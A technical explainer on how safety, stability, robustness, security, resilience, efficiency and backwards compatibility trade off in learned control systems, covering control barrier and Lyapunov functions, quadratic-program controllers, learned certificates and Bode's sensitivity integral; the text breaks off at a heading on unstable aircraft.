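# Conflicts between the safety-related properties of learned systems, and how engineers trade them off

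## What do safety, security, stability, robustness, resilience, efficiency and backwards compatibility mean?

A learned system is a machine or program with at least one part that engineers have fitted to data instead of writing by hand. The fitted part may be the perception system, which turns camera images into a list of objects, the dynamics model, which predicts how the machine will move, or the controller, which picks the next action. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and many drones are learned systems. Engineers want them to have seven properties: safety, security, stability, robustness, resilience, efficiency and compatibility with earlier versions. Improving one often worsens another. For example, a car that brakes more readily will hit fewer pedestrians but take longer to arrive.

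Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering and machine learning. Both fields use the words "stability" and "robustness", but with different meanings. Control engineering studies how to keep a machine on course by measuring what it does and correcting it, and its definitions mostly describe motion over time. Machine learning studies programs fitted to data, and its definitions mostly describe how often a model errs.

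### The feedback loop

Take a delivery robot that carries parcels through an office building. A trained network estimates from camera images where the robot stands and what lies ahead, and a controller, also partly learned, sets the wheels. The robot measures, acts and measures again, many times a second. In the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on ten years of work between the two fields, such a robot obeys

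x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

The time step is k, and x(k) is the state, such as the robot's position and speed. The action is u(k). The disturbance w(k) is whatever pushes the robot off its predicted course, such as a slipping wheel. The function f, called the dynamics, gives the next state. The controller, or policy, is a rule u(k) = π(x(k)) that turns the measured state into an action. The controller and the robot, each acting on the other, form the closed loop. Engineers may use data to fit f, π, or the network that estimates x. A model fitted to finite data is always slightly wrong, and Schoellig and colleagues count that error as part of w.

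A one-dimensional version makes the definitions concrete. Let x be the robot's position along a corridor in metres, with the drop-off point at 0, negative numbers before it and positive numbers past it. The robot moves in separate pushes, and u is the length of push that the controller orders. The engineers fitted their model of the wheels on carpet, but this corridor has polished tiles, on which the robot rolls one and a half times as far as ordered:

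x(k+1) = x(k) + 1.5·u(k) + w(k).

The controller still uses the carpet model and commands the remaining distance, u = −x, so the closed loop is x(k+1) = −0.5·x(k) + w(k). Without slip, a robot that starts 4 metres short of the drop-off point rolls to 2 metres past it, then back to 1 metre short, then to half a metre past, and so on.

### Stability and safety in control

A target state x̄, where the undisturbed system would stay put, is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. Formally, ‖x(k) − x̄‖ ≤ γ(‖x(0) − x̄‖) for every later step k and every start within some distance of the target, where γ is a continuous, increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Asymptotic stability also requires the system to converge to the target, so the bound on the right also depends on k and shrinks to zero as k grows. The usual way to prove either one, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr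 Lyapunov, is to find a function V that behaves like energy, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and show that it never rises along the motion (for stability) or falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance from the target (for asymptotic stability). For the robot on the tiles, V = x² shows asymptotic stability, because each push reduces V to a quarter of its previous value.

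Now suppose the corridor has a glass door, with a line painted in front of it 1 metre past the drop-off point. The robot must keep x ≤ 1 to stay behind the line. The robot that started 4 metres short crosses the line on its first push, although it would have converged to its target if the door had not been there.

At −4 the robot was breaking no rule, but a system that satisfies its constraints now may have no way of satisfying them later, as Schoellig and colleagues stress. Control engineers therefore define safety using forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. They look for such a set inside the permitted region and treat it as the safe set. On the tiles, with this policy and no slip, the largest such set is the stretch from −2 to 1. A robot at −2 lands exactly on the line, and a robot anywhere else in the stretch lands short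 of it.

If the motors are switched off, the robot fails in the opposite way. Its state never changes, so it never crosses the line and is always safe, but it never delivers the parcel. It is also stable in the weaker sense, since it stays exactly as near to the target as it began, but it is not asymptotically stable, since it never gets closer. Because safety and stability are separate properties, engineers certify stability with a control Lyapunov function, which some available action can always decrease, and safety with a control barrier function, which some available action can always keep from falling below zero.

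Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial, error and reward, often works with a looser idea of safety. The designer assigns a cost c to each violation and requires only that the expected total stay within a budget d:

E[ Σ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ d.

If c counts collisions and the budget is 0.01 per delivery, a robot that hits somebody once in a hundred deliveries satisfies the constraint. A related method, the soft constraint, permits a violation but adds a penalty for it to the objective that the controller minimises. Schoellig and colleagues justify such relaxations on the grounds that strict satisfaction may be infeasible or far too conservative under uncertainty. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it applies to averages, not to each trip.

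Even under the strict definition, a safe robot is only guaranteed to stay within the set of states that an engineer specified. If the engineer overlooked a staircase and included its top step in the set, the robot can stay in the set and still fall. The proof also requires the robot's true state or a bound on the error in the estimated state, and a learned perception network does not come with such a bound.

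### Robustness, stated twice

In control, robustness means acceptable behaviour under a stated range of disturbances and model errors. One common form is input-to-state stability:

‖x(k) − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w‖ so far).

The β term is the effect of the starting point, which fades with time, while the γ term is the lasting effect of the disturbance. Suppose the wheels slip by up to 20 centimetres per push. The robot's distance from the drop-off point is then at most 0.5ᵏ·|x(0)| + 0.4, so it ends up within 40 centimetres of that point and stays there. Slip also shrinks the safe set. From −2 the robot might now overshoot the line, and the furthest safe start becomes −1.6, since half of 1.6 plus 0.2 is 1. The robot may no longer start in the 40 centimetres of corridor between −2 and −1.6, which are now a margin, a distance deliberately kept from a limit to allow for error.

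Machine learning has two main versions of robustness. The first concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model errs. A classifier m is robust at an image z with correct label y if m(z + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε might mean that no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst permitted change. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is a permitted change. The second version concerns data that changes without an adversary. For example, the delivery robot's makers collected their images by day and the robot works at night, or the company redecorates. This version is measured by accuracy on the new data, which high robust accuracy does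 not guarantee.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, try to bring these together. In their approach, the designer lists the influences that should not matter, such as sensor noise, sensor drift or an attack, and sets a lower and an upper limit for each. The model is robust if the probability of each output given the input, P(Y|X), is the same under any two circumstances within those limits. Because the limits are written down, a tester can check them. Exact equality is hard for a neural network to achieve, though, so in practice an engineer would have to accept "nearly the same". Taken alone, the definition would also count a detector as perfectly robust if it reported an empty corridor whatever the camera showed. Ullrich and colleagues add a second property, sensitivity, for circumstances to which a system must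 respond, such as a small change in the behaviour of a child on the pavement, which should change what a car does.

### The other meanings of "stability"

A machine-learning theorist who calls a training procedure stable usually means that it is insensitive to the training sample. The procedure is stable with constant β if replacing any one training example and retraining changes the loss on any input by at most β. (This β is a number, unrelated to the function above.) A small β limits how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. This kind of stability is a property of the training procedure and doesn't depend on how the robot moves.

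Researchers who train one model on a series of tasks use "stability" differently, to mean the retention of old skills. A delivery robot that has learned to navigate corridors, and then trains only on using lifts, may get worse at corridors. The standard measure is the accuracy lost on the old task. The opposing quality, the ease with which the model learns new things, is called plasticity.

In work on causality, a model is stable if it isn't affected by a shift in the data, which most people would call robustness. Ullrich and colleagues contrast this usage with the control engineer's. For models with an internal memory, they propose a definition closer to Lyapunov's, in which the model's input-output behaviour may jump when circumstances change but must then change less and less from step to step. An object tracker that loses a pedestrian behind a van, for example, should settle again in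 this way. None of these senses implies the control engineer's. The robot on the tiles could come from a training procedure with a tiny β, forget nothing, and still swing back and forth past the drop-off point.

### Before the event and after it

Security is the ability to withstand people who try to make a system fail or misuse it, whereas robustness need not involve an opponent. *Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) covers replay attacks, in which an intruder records sensor readings and later feeds them to the controller in place of the current ones. The delivery robot would then steer using readings from ten minutes ago, when the corridor was empty. A controller built to tolerate 20 centimetres of slip doesn't prevent this, because the intruder need not keep the error within that limit. Adversarial examples can involve both properties.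 They are a robustness problem when ε is fixed, and become a security problem when a real attacker can choose how much to change.

Huang and colleagues classify robustness and security as pre-event concepts, because designers build them in by foreseeing disturbances and attacks. They classify resilience as a post-event concept, the ability to recover once a disturbance or attack has got through. They argue that systems need resilience because perfect security would make a system unusable and perfect robustness would badly degrade its performance, so any system worth having will leave some events uncovered. The scheme is useful but not entirely consistent, since their own definition of security includes withstanding "unanticipated events", which is hard to reconcile with foresight.

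Engineers measure resilience by plotting a system's performance over time and comparing the curve before and after a disruption. A more resilient system loses less performance and recovers faster. Some systems never return to their earlier level, and the measurement then includes the lasting shortfall.

Other writers define resilience more broadly. In *Digital Guardians*, a survey of systems that join computers to physical equipment, Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026) include withstanding an event, recovering from it and adapting to it. They also insist that resilience covers events the system was not designed to handle. Full recovery from such events is rare, so they recommend planning for recovery that is "just good enough" to keep the critical functions going. If the delivery robot's camera failed, for example, it might abandon the delivery and return slowly to its dock by touch. A merely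 robust system would not relax its task in this way.

The historical cases that Bagchi and colleagues describe show that resilience, the ability to recover after an event, depends partly on work done before it. Japan's internet largely held up through the 2011 earthquake, which they credit to both fast repairs and the spare network lines operators had already installed. Ukraine strengthened its power grid after a malware attack in 2015, and the grid at first withstood the war well, but under the coordinated attacks of 2024 and 2025 it fell to about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity. Someone has to pay for much of a system's resilience in advance, out of the same budget as robustness and security, and enough resilience for one opponent can be too little for the next campaign.

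### Efficiency, backwards compatibility and the software standard

Efficiency means getting the task done with little time, energy, computation or data. Control engineers try to minimise a cost function J, which may combine the energy used with the distance from the target. Machine-learning engineers more often measure the computation used for each decision and the number of examples needed for training. In a robot, computation time also affects control. If perception takes 80 milliseconds and the robot drives at 2 metres per second, it travels 16 centimetres before it can react to anything.

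An updated system is backwards compatible if it still gets right what the old one got right and still works with what people have built around it. Conventional software engineers mostly worry about the second condition, such as whether file formats and connections still work. Learned components add a subtler failure called a negative flip, in which the updated system gets wrong something the old one got right. For example, a new perception network can be more accurate overall but miss a yellow wet-floor sign that the old network always caught.

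A third vocabulary comes from the software industry. *Systems and software engineering* (2023), ISO/IEC standard 25010, divides the quality of a computing product into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Safety is new in this edition. The online guide *ISO 25010* defines it as avoiding states that endanger human life, health, property or the environment. One part of safety, operational constraint, resembles forward invariance because it requires the product to stay within safe states when it meets a hazard. Another part, fail safe, requires an automatic return to a safe condition after a failure. Compatibility in the standard concerns other products running at the same time, so backwards compatibility between versions of the same product fits better under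 replaceability, a part of flexibility. The standard has no separate entries for stability, robustness or resilience.

| Property | Typical measures in control | Typical measures in machine learning | Nearest entry in ISO/IEC 25010:2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Forward invariance of the safe set; smallest distance to its edge | Expected violations against a budget | Safety |
| Security | Damage possible under a stated attack | Share of attacks that succeed, given the attacker's access | Security |
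| Stability | Distance from the target over time; speed of convergence | Change in loss after swapping one training example; accuracy lost on old tasks | None |
| Robustness | Largest disturbance with acceptable behaviour; deviation that it leaves | Robust accuracy; accuracy on changed data | Fault tolerance, under reliability |
| Resilience | Depth of the performance loss; recovery time; lasting shortfall | Time and data needed to regain accuracy after a disruption | Recoverability, under reliability |
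| Efficiency | Time, energy or combined cost J | Computation per decision; training examples needed | Performance efficiency |
| Backwards compatibility | Old guarantees and connections that still hold after an update | Share of negative flips | Replaceability, under flexibility |

The rows have no common unit. A companion standard on measurement, in draft as ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), provides measures for the nine characteristics but sets no pass thresholds, on the grounds that acceptable values depend on the kind of product and its users' needs. The people who specify the robot therefore have to decide how many centimetres of margin are worth a minute of delivery time.

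### What counts as a trade-off

Suppose engineers have three designs for the delivery robot. Design A finishes its round in 20 minutes and stays at least 0.5 metres from people. Design B takes 25 minutes and stays at least 0.9 metres away. Design C takes 26 minutes and stays at least 0.6 metres away. B is faster than C and keeps farther from people, so nobody should choose C. Choosing between A and B means giving up either some speed or some distance. These two designs form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of designs that engineers cannot improve in one property without worsening another. A trade-off is a move along this frontier, so going from C to B is an improvement but not a trade-off.

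The frontier depends on which designs engineers consider and which properties they measure. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology robotics competition, set in a simulated warehouse, as a test bed for the tension between agility, performance and safety. Competitors direct a floor robot, a robot hanging from an overhead gantry and four automated vehicles. In one study, researchers added a program that checks during the run how far the gantry robot is from a human operator. If a contest measured only speed, a team whose robots passed dangerously close to people could win, and the results would show no trade-off.

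When two properties do pull against each other, the reason may be any of three, and the remedy depends on which.

Some conflicts are provably unavoidable under stated assumptions. Suppose the painted line is moved to 10 centimetres past the drop-off point, and the wheels can slip by up to 20 centimetres during a push in a way the robot can neither predict nor correct. Under any policy, the robot may land up to 20 centimetres to either side of the spot it aims for. To be certain of not crossing the line, it must aim at least 10 centimetres short, which raises its worst error at the drop-off point from 20 centimetres to 30. A better controller can't avoid this conflict, but tyres that limit slip to 10 centimetres would remove it by changing one of the assumptions.

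Other conflicts arise because two properties depend on the same limited resource. Suppose the robot's computer has 100 milliseconds for each decision. A larger perception network that works better in bad light takes 80 of them, leaving 20 for both planning and checking that incoming messages are genuine. Robustness and security conflict here only because they share a processor. A faster processor would satisfy both, but it would use more battery power, which might then become the limited resource.

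The last sort of conflict comes from the method. In the earlier example with the line at 1 metre and the badly fitted wheel model, ignoring slip, an engineer who has not found the fault might protect the door by ordering only a fifth of the remaining distance at each push. The closed loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k). The robot no longer overshoots, but it needs six pushes to get from 4 metres away to within half a metre of the drop-off point. The old policy needed three with no door in the way. Anyone comparing those two policies would conclude that safety requires halving the speed. But if the model is refitted on tiles, the robot stops at the drop-off point after a single push, which is faster than either policy, and it does not cross the line.

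The evidence needed also differs. A single design that does better on both properties shows that an earlier conflict came from the method. Showing that a conflict is unavoidable requires a proof, however many attempts to avoid it have failed. Huang and colleagues' remark about perfect security and perfect robustness shows that the extremes are ruinous, but leaves open whether a further small gain in security requires giving anything up.

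## Can a controller keep a system both stable and safe?

A controller can keep many systems both stable and safe, but proving each property separately does not prove that a controller can achieve both at once. Each action has to bring the system nearer to its target and keep it inside the safe set, and in some states no action does both. If a pillar stands between the delivery robot and its drop-off point, the action that shortens the remaining distance fastest also drives the robot into the pillar. Engineers usually put safety first, so the robot will not hit the pillar, but it may stop in front of it permanently.

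### Two inequalities on one action

The equations are simpler if the controller acts continuously instead of in separate pushes. The state then changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the drift, the system's motion with no action, and g(x) converts the action u into motion. Any function V of the state changes at the rate V̇ = ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇V(x) points in the direction in which V rises fastest.

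V is a control Lyapunov function if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and every state has some action u with

∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −γ(V(x)).

The function γ is increasing and γ(0) = 0, so V has to fall faster the higher it is. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and every state has some action u with

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

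where α is also increasing and zero at zero. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the system nears the edge, and on the edge itself h may not fall at all. A controller that always satisfies this inequality therefore makes the safe set forward invariant.

Both inequalities are linear in u. With two motors, the possible actions form a plane, and each inequality limits the controller to actions on one side of a straight line. The definitions ensure that some action satisfies each inequality alone, but not that the two allowed regions overlap.

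In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada proposed a controller that copes when the regions do not overlap. At every moment it solves a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints that a computer can solve quickly:

minimise |u|² + p·w²

subject to ∇V·(f + gu) ≤ −γ(V) + w

and ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h).

The slack w is the amount by which V fails to fall at the required rate, and p is a positive weight that penalizes slack. The safety constraint has no slack, so the program always has a solution and sacrifices stability when the two aims conflict. Engineers have since used the program for cruise control, walking robots and teams of robots. It guarantees only safety, because nothing in it ensures that V starts falling again after a conflict.

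### The point that stops behind an obstacle

V can stop falling permanently even in one of the simplest systems there is, as Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed. In their example a point in the plane moves with exactly the velocity that the controller orders, so ẋ = u. The goal is the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The two functions are

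V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² and h = 0.5·|x − (0, 3)|² − 0.5·1.5²,

with γ(V) = V and α(h) = h. Each is valid by itself. Heading straight for the origin always lowers V, and heading away from the obstacle's centre always raises h.

Now put the point at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal and touching it. There V = 10.125, h = 0, ∇V = (0, 4.5) and ∇h = (0, 1.5), so the program becomes

minimise u₁² + u₂² + p·w² subject to 4.5u₂ ≤ −10.125 + w and 1.5u₂ ≥ 0.

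Without slack, the stability constraint would require a downward speed of at least 2.25, into the obstacle, but the safety constraint rules out any downward speed. The sideways speed u₁ appears in neither constraint, and any nonzero value increases the objective, so u₁ is zero in the solution. The minimum is at u = (0, 0) with w = 10.125, and the point stands still. A larger p increases the penalty on the slack without changing the solution.

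This matters because a small nudge does not send the point round the obstacle. Suppose a nudge moves it along the edge to x₁ = 0.3, where x₂ is about 4.47. The lower height reduces V by 0.136, but the sideways displacement adds 3·0.3² = 0.27, so V rises from 10.125 to about 10.26. Along the edge, the program moves the point in whichever direction lowers V, so it returns the point to the top, which is a local minimum of V along the edge. Farther from the top, V keeps rising until it reaches 12.15 at (1.37, 3.6), then falls towards the bottom of the obstacle. The point would have to pass through that higher V to get round, and the controller never moves it along the edge in a direction that raises V.

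In simulations by Reis and colleagues, trajectories that began near the top of the obstacle converged to (0, 4.5). One that began at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, also failed to reach the origin. The point (0, 4.5) is asymptotically stable, so the controller stabilised the system there instead of at the origin.

The outcome changes with the round function V = 0.5(x₁² + x₂²). Its value and gradient at (0, 4.5) are the same as before, so the program still returns zero velocity there. But the same nudge now adds only 0.045 to V through the sideways displacement, while the change in height still subtracts 0.136. V therefore falls, and the program moves the point further in the direction of the nudge, around the obstacle and on to the goal.

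Whether the top of the obstacle traps or repels the point depends on λ in V = 0.5(λx₁² + x₂²). When the point moves a small distance s along the edge from the top, the sideways displacement adds 0.5λs² to V. The edge also curves down by s²/3, which reduces V by 1.5s². The top therefore traps the point if λ is above 3 and repels it if λ is below 3. It traps the point under the first function, which has λ = 6, and repels it under the round one, which has λ = 1.

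Reis and colleagues give a general test of this kind, which compares how sharply V and h curve. The test as worded is too strict because it requires the inequality to hold in every direction, and their own example fails it in the vertical direction. Their proof uses only the directions along the edge, and Reis and Aguiar (2024) state a more general version restricted to those directions in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*.

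### How much of the conflict is unavoidable?

The choice of V caused the trap, but the standstill has a more basic cause, which can be shown for a point that moves exactly as commanded. Any control Lyapunov function V defined on the whole plane slopes everywhere except at the goal, so its highest value on the obstacle must lie on the obstacle's edge. At that highest point, the uphill direction points straight out of the obstacle, so every velocity that lowers V leads into it. Stability and safety therefore conflict in at least one place on the edge, whichever V is chosen. The round function has one such point, at (0, 4.5), and the elongated one has two, at (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6).

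A point like this does not trap the system. V is at its highest along the edge there, so a nudge in either direction normally frees the system. Traps such as the one at (0, 4.5) are extra collision points that a badly shaped V creates.

A better formula for the controller will not remove the last standstill. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, cite an older topological result that no smooth motion rule can bring every starting point round such an obstacle to the goal. Some starting points behind the obstacle lead round it on the left and others on the right. Under a smooth rule, paths from neighbouring starting points stay close together for any given time, so there must be a starting point between the two groups whose path goes round neither side.

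In practice, the robot is unlikely to start exactly on that dividing line, and sensor noise or a slipping wheel would soon push it off, though it might linger there. A controller that uses a switch to commit to one side and remember the choice is not a smooth rule in this sense. Tan and Dimarogonas list such designs among the open problems.

### Repairs

Reis and colleagues remove the trap by rotating V while the system runs. They replace V(x) with V(Qx), where Q is a rotation, and the program also computes the speed of rotation. A third constraint keeps the gradients of V and h from lining up near the edge, which they must do for the system to stand still there. In simulation, with the same obstacle and the same starting points, every trajectory reached the origin. The method also worked on two systems with a nonlinear drift. It needs an elongated V, because rotating a round one changes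 nothing. It also needs the enlarged program to have a solution at every moment. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that Reis and colleagues assume this without proof.

Tan and Dimarogonas instead modify the program, mainly to prevent standstills that don't involve an obstacle. Suppose the drift pushes the robot away from the goal, as in ẋ = x + u, with V = 0.5|x|². The original program weighs effort against slack, and the robot comes to rest where drift and action cancel, at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal. It stops one unit short with p = 2 and a tenth of a unit short with p = 200.

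In their remedy, the engineer first designs a controller that would reach the goal if nothing stood in the way, here u = −2x. The program then minimises the correction to that controller instead of the whole action. They prove that the safe set remains forward invariant, that the goal is the only equilibrium in its interior, and that the system converges to the goal from nearby starts. The robot in the example reaches the goal for any value of p.

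The robot can still get stuck on the edge of the safe region under both programs. With an obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), it can stop at (0, 6), and the proof shows that no choice of p removes this point under the modified program. Under the old program, tuning p can move a standstill. In an example with a robot that has a position and a velocity, trajectories ended at two points on the edge when p was 0.1, and at points in the interior when p was 1 or 10. The modified program brought that robot to its goal for every p tested.

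A third approach is to design V with the obstacle in mind. Reis and Aguiar call V compatible with an obstacle if the program creates no stable resting place other than the goal. For the point in the plane, lowering λ from 6 to below 3 achieves this. They automate the choice of V for linear systems and for driftless systems whose actions can push the state in every direction, provided V is quadratic and the obstacles are elliptical. An optimiser searches for the compatible V closest to the engineer's original. While the obstacle's safety constraint is limiting the motion, the running controller reshapes V towards the compatible version, and afterwards it lets V return to the original.

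They tested this on a system with three elliptical obstacles. Trajectories got stuck on the third obstacle with a fixed V, but every start they tried led to the origin with the reshaped V. A harder system, with only one action to steer two state variables, gave the same result. They also prove, in line with the argument above, that in general some standstills on the edge cannot be eliminated, only made repelling. Their method does not exclude limit cycles, in which the system circles forever without settling.

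### When one function certifies both properties

These repairs start from a V and an h that somebody has already chosen. A more basic question is whether any suitable pair exists for a given target and safe set. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, answer it with a stricter notion of compatibility. Their pair is strictly compatible if two conditions hold:

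- for every state except the target, some action u gives ∇V·(f + gu) < 0;
- for every state on the edge of the safe set, one and the same action gives both ∇V·(f + gu) < 0 and ∇h·(f + gu) > 0.

On the edge, then, the system must be able to approach its target and move strictly inwards at once. The theorem assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded, with the target in its interior, and that the system is well behaved near the target, for instance that small actions suffice to steer it there. Under these assumptions a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when there is a single smooth function W that

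- is zero at the target and positive elsewhere;
- can be decreased by some action in every state except the target;
- is at most 1 on the safe set and nowhere else, and equals 1 exactly on the edge.

One direction of the proof is immediate. Given W, set V = W and h = 1 − W, so any action that lowers V raises h. For the other direction, Quartz and colleagues combine local actions into one smooth controller and take a Lyapunov function V for it. They follow the trajectory through each state x, forwards or backwards in time, to the point where it crosses the edge of the safe set, and define W(x) as V(x) divided by V at that point. V falls along every trajectory, so this ratio is below 1 inside the safe set and above 1 outside it.

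They illustrate the construction on a line, with ẋ = −x and a safe stretch from −2 to 1, the same stretch the corridor robot had on its tiles. The usual choice, V = 0.5x², cannot describe this stretch because the states where V is below a given level always form an interval symmetric about the target. Dividing V on each side of the target by its value at that side's boundary gives W = x² to the right and W = x²/4 to the left, so W equals 1 at both ends. With such a W, Eduardo Sontag's explicit formula yields a controller that is both safe and stabilising, without slack. The idea of merging the two functions is older, but Quartz and colleagues recount that the conditions in a 2016 proposal could not be met without stringent requirements on the safe set.

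The theorem also implies that if no such W exists for a specification, every candidate pair has a state where the two conditions conflict. Changing V or h, or increasing p, will not remove the conflict. A controller might still succeed by moving the system exactly along the edge of the safe set, but an arbitrarily small disturbance could then push it out.

The theorem does not apply directly to the round obstacle, because the safe set is the whole plane outside the obstacle, which is unbounded. Suppose a round fence encloses the goal and the obstacle, so that the safe set is a disc with a hole in it. A strictly compatible pair would then yield a smooth controller that takes every safe start to the goal. The topological result rules out such a controller, so neither the pair nor W exists. The engineer has to change the specification. One way is to require convergence only from almost every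 start, which the round V achieved. Another is to forbid a strip of safe floor that runs from the back of the obstacle to the fence. The remaining safe set has no hole, and a single function then exists for a point that moves as commanded.

### Learned certificates

Finding a V is easy for a point in the plane but hard for most nonlinear systems, so researchers train neural networks to represent it. The network takes a state x and returns a number V(x). The training program samples many states and computes how far V falls short of the required decrease at each one under the current controller. It then adjusts the network, and often the controller too, to reduce the average squared shortfall.

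Engineers train a barrier function h in a similar way. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, grows where h falls faster than its inequality permits or has the wrong sign on states that engineers have marked safe or unsafe.

A small loss on the samples does not prove that the inequality holds at the states between them. A certificate therefore needs a verifier, a program that either proves the inequality over a whole region or returns a state that violates it. Engineers add that state to the training data, then retrain and verify again. These rounds can take a lot of computing time, so researchers have recently tried to build parts of the proof into the network.

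Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, train a controller together with a function V that certifies stability. They set V(x) = |G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network whose structure limits how much it can stretch or shrink the distance between two states. This structure ensures that V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and grows without limit with distance from it, so training only has to make V decrease as the system moves. The controller combines a linear part with a nonlinear correction that acts only where the linear part fails to lower V fast enough. During training, they minimise the difference between the system's motion and a corrected copy, from which they have subtracted whatever keeps V from falling at the required rate.

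The system is guaranteed to converge exponentially in a neighbourhood of the target even if training goes badly, because the correction fades faster than the linear part as the state approaches the target. The size of that neighbourhood is not fixed in advance. The system is guaranteed to converge from every starting state only if the remaining difference stays below the required rate at all states outside the neighbourhood, and somebody has to verify this after training.

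The two test systems are small, with two state variables each and exactly known equations. One has a destabilising cubic term, and the other is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example that oscillates on its own. Pauli and Barreau searched random states, in the training region and in one 1.4 times as wide, for places where no action would lower the learned V. They found none, but note that this is not a formal certificate. The search also does not show whether the learned controller always chooses an action that lowers V. For both systems they give a quadratic V that works everywhere, so engineers can already solve these problems by hand.

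Their framework contains no safe set. An engineer who also needs safety might train h separately and combine the two networks in the quadratic program, but then the conflict between stability and safety can return. Both 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² and 0.5(x₁² + x₂²) are valid Lyapunov functions for the point in the plane, so training could drive the loss to zero on either, and either would pass verification. The loss has no term for the obstacle, so it is a matter of chance whether the learned V traps the point behind it. A safety filter over a learned controller raises the same difficulty, because the proof that V decreases covers only the controller's own action, not the one the filter substitutes.

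Training the two networks together can address this. Quartz and colleagues' condition linking V and h concerns only the edge of the safe set, so a designer could sample states there and penalise those where no action satisfies both inequalities. For the point in the plane, the penalised states are those where the two gradients point the same way. The designer could also train a single network for W, since the theorem shows that a suitable W exists for every specification that a strictly compatible pair could meet.

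Neither approach can succeed completely when the safe set has a hole in it. Some violation will remain behind the obstacle however much data is used and however large the network is, and the designer can't tell from the loss alone whether the cause is the hole or too little training. The designer can then only aim for Reis and Aguiar's weaker property, that every equilibrium left on the edge of the safe set is unstable.

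## What does robustness cost a feedback controller?

Feedback reduces the effect of some disturbances and increases the effect of others. The delivery robot that overshoots on polished tiles follows x(k+1) = −0.5·x(k) + w(k). If its wheels slip 20 centimetres forward on every push, it settles about 13 centimetres past the drop-off point, whereas without feedback it would drift 20 centimetres further each time. If the slip alternates between 20 centimetres forward and 20 back, the robot ends up swinging between two points 80 centimetres apart, compared with 20 centimetres without feedback. The swing is larger because each correction comes one push late, when the next slip is already moving the robot the same way.

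### Bode's integral

Engineers work out this balance for all disturbances at once by splitting them into sine waves, from slow drifts to fast vibrations. They measure the frequency ω in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). The loop transfer function L(jω) describes the size and timing of the signal that comes back round the loop when a wave of frequency ω enters it. The sensitivity function is

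S(jω) = 1 / (1 + L(jω)).

The size of the sensitivity function, |S|, is the error with feedback divided by the error without it. At |S| = 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the error, and at |S| = 2, feedback doubles the error.

L is usually a ratio of two polynomials. The roots of the numerator are its zeros and the roots of the denominator its poles. A pole with a positive real part p is unstable, which means that some motion of the system grows like e^(pt) unless feedback restrains it. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a law for loops without such poles, and later engineers extended it. If L has at least two more poles than zeros and the closed loop is stable, then

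∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L).

When L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others. Unstable poles make the right-hand side positive, so the total deterioration exceeds the total improvement.

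The condition on poles and zeros reflects how real hardware responds weakly and late to fast signals. With exactly two more poles than zeros, L is close to −c/ω² at high frequencies, for some constant c. If c is positive, as it usually is, the minus sign means the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the disturbance.

Suppose an engineer wants |S| = 0.1 up to 1 rad/s, and the hardware responds well enough to be useful up to 10 rad/s. Above that the loop does almost nothing, so |S| is about 1. The improvement contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30 to the integral. The remaining 9 rad/s must contribute +2.30, an average of 0.256, which corresponds to |S| = 1.3 if the engineer spreads it evenly. One unstable pole at 1 rad/s increases the required contribution by π, which raises the average to 5.44/9 = 0.60 and |S| to 1.8. If the usable bandwidth is only 2 rad/s, the stable loop must contribute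 the whole +2.30 over a band 1 rad/s wide.

| Unstable pole | Usable bandwidth | \|S\| above 1 rad/s, spread evenly | Closest approach of L to −1, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 rad/s | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| 1 rad/s | 10 rad/s | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| None | 2 rad/s | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 rad/s | 2 rad/s | 230 | 0.004 |

The last column, 1/|S|, measures robustness. If L(jω) equals −1 at some frequency, the returning signal exactly sustains the disturbance and the system oscillates by itself. When L comes within 0.1 of −1, a loop gain 11 per cent higher than the engineer assumed can start the oscillation.

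### Unstable aircraft

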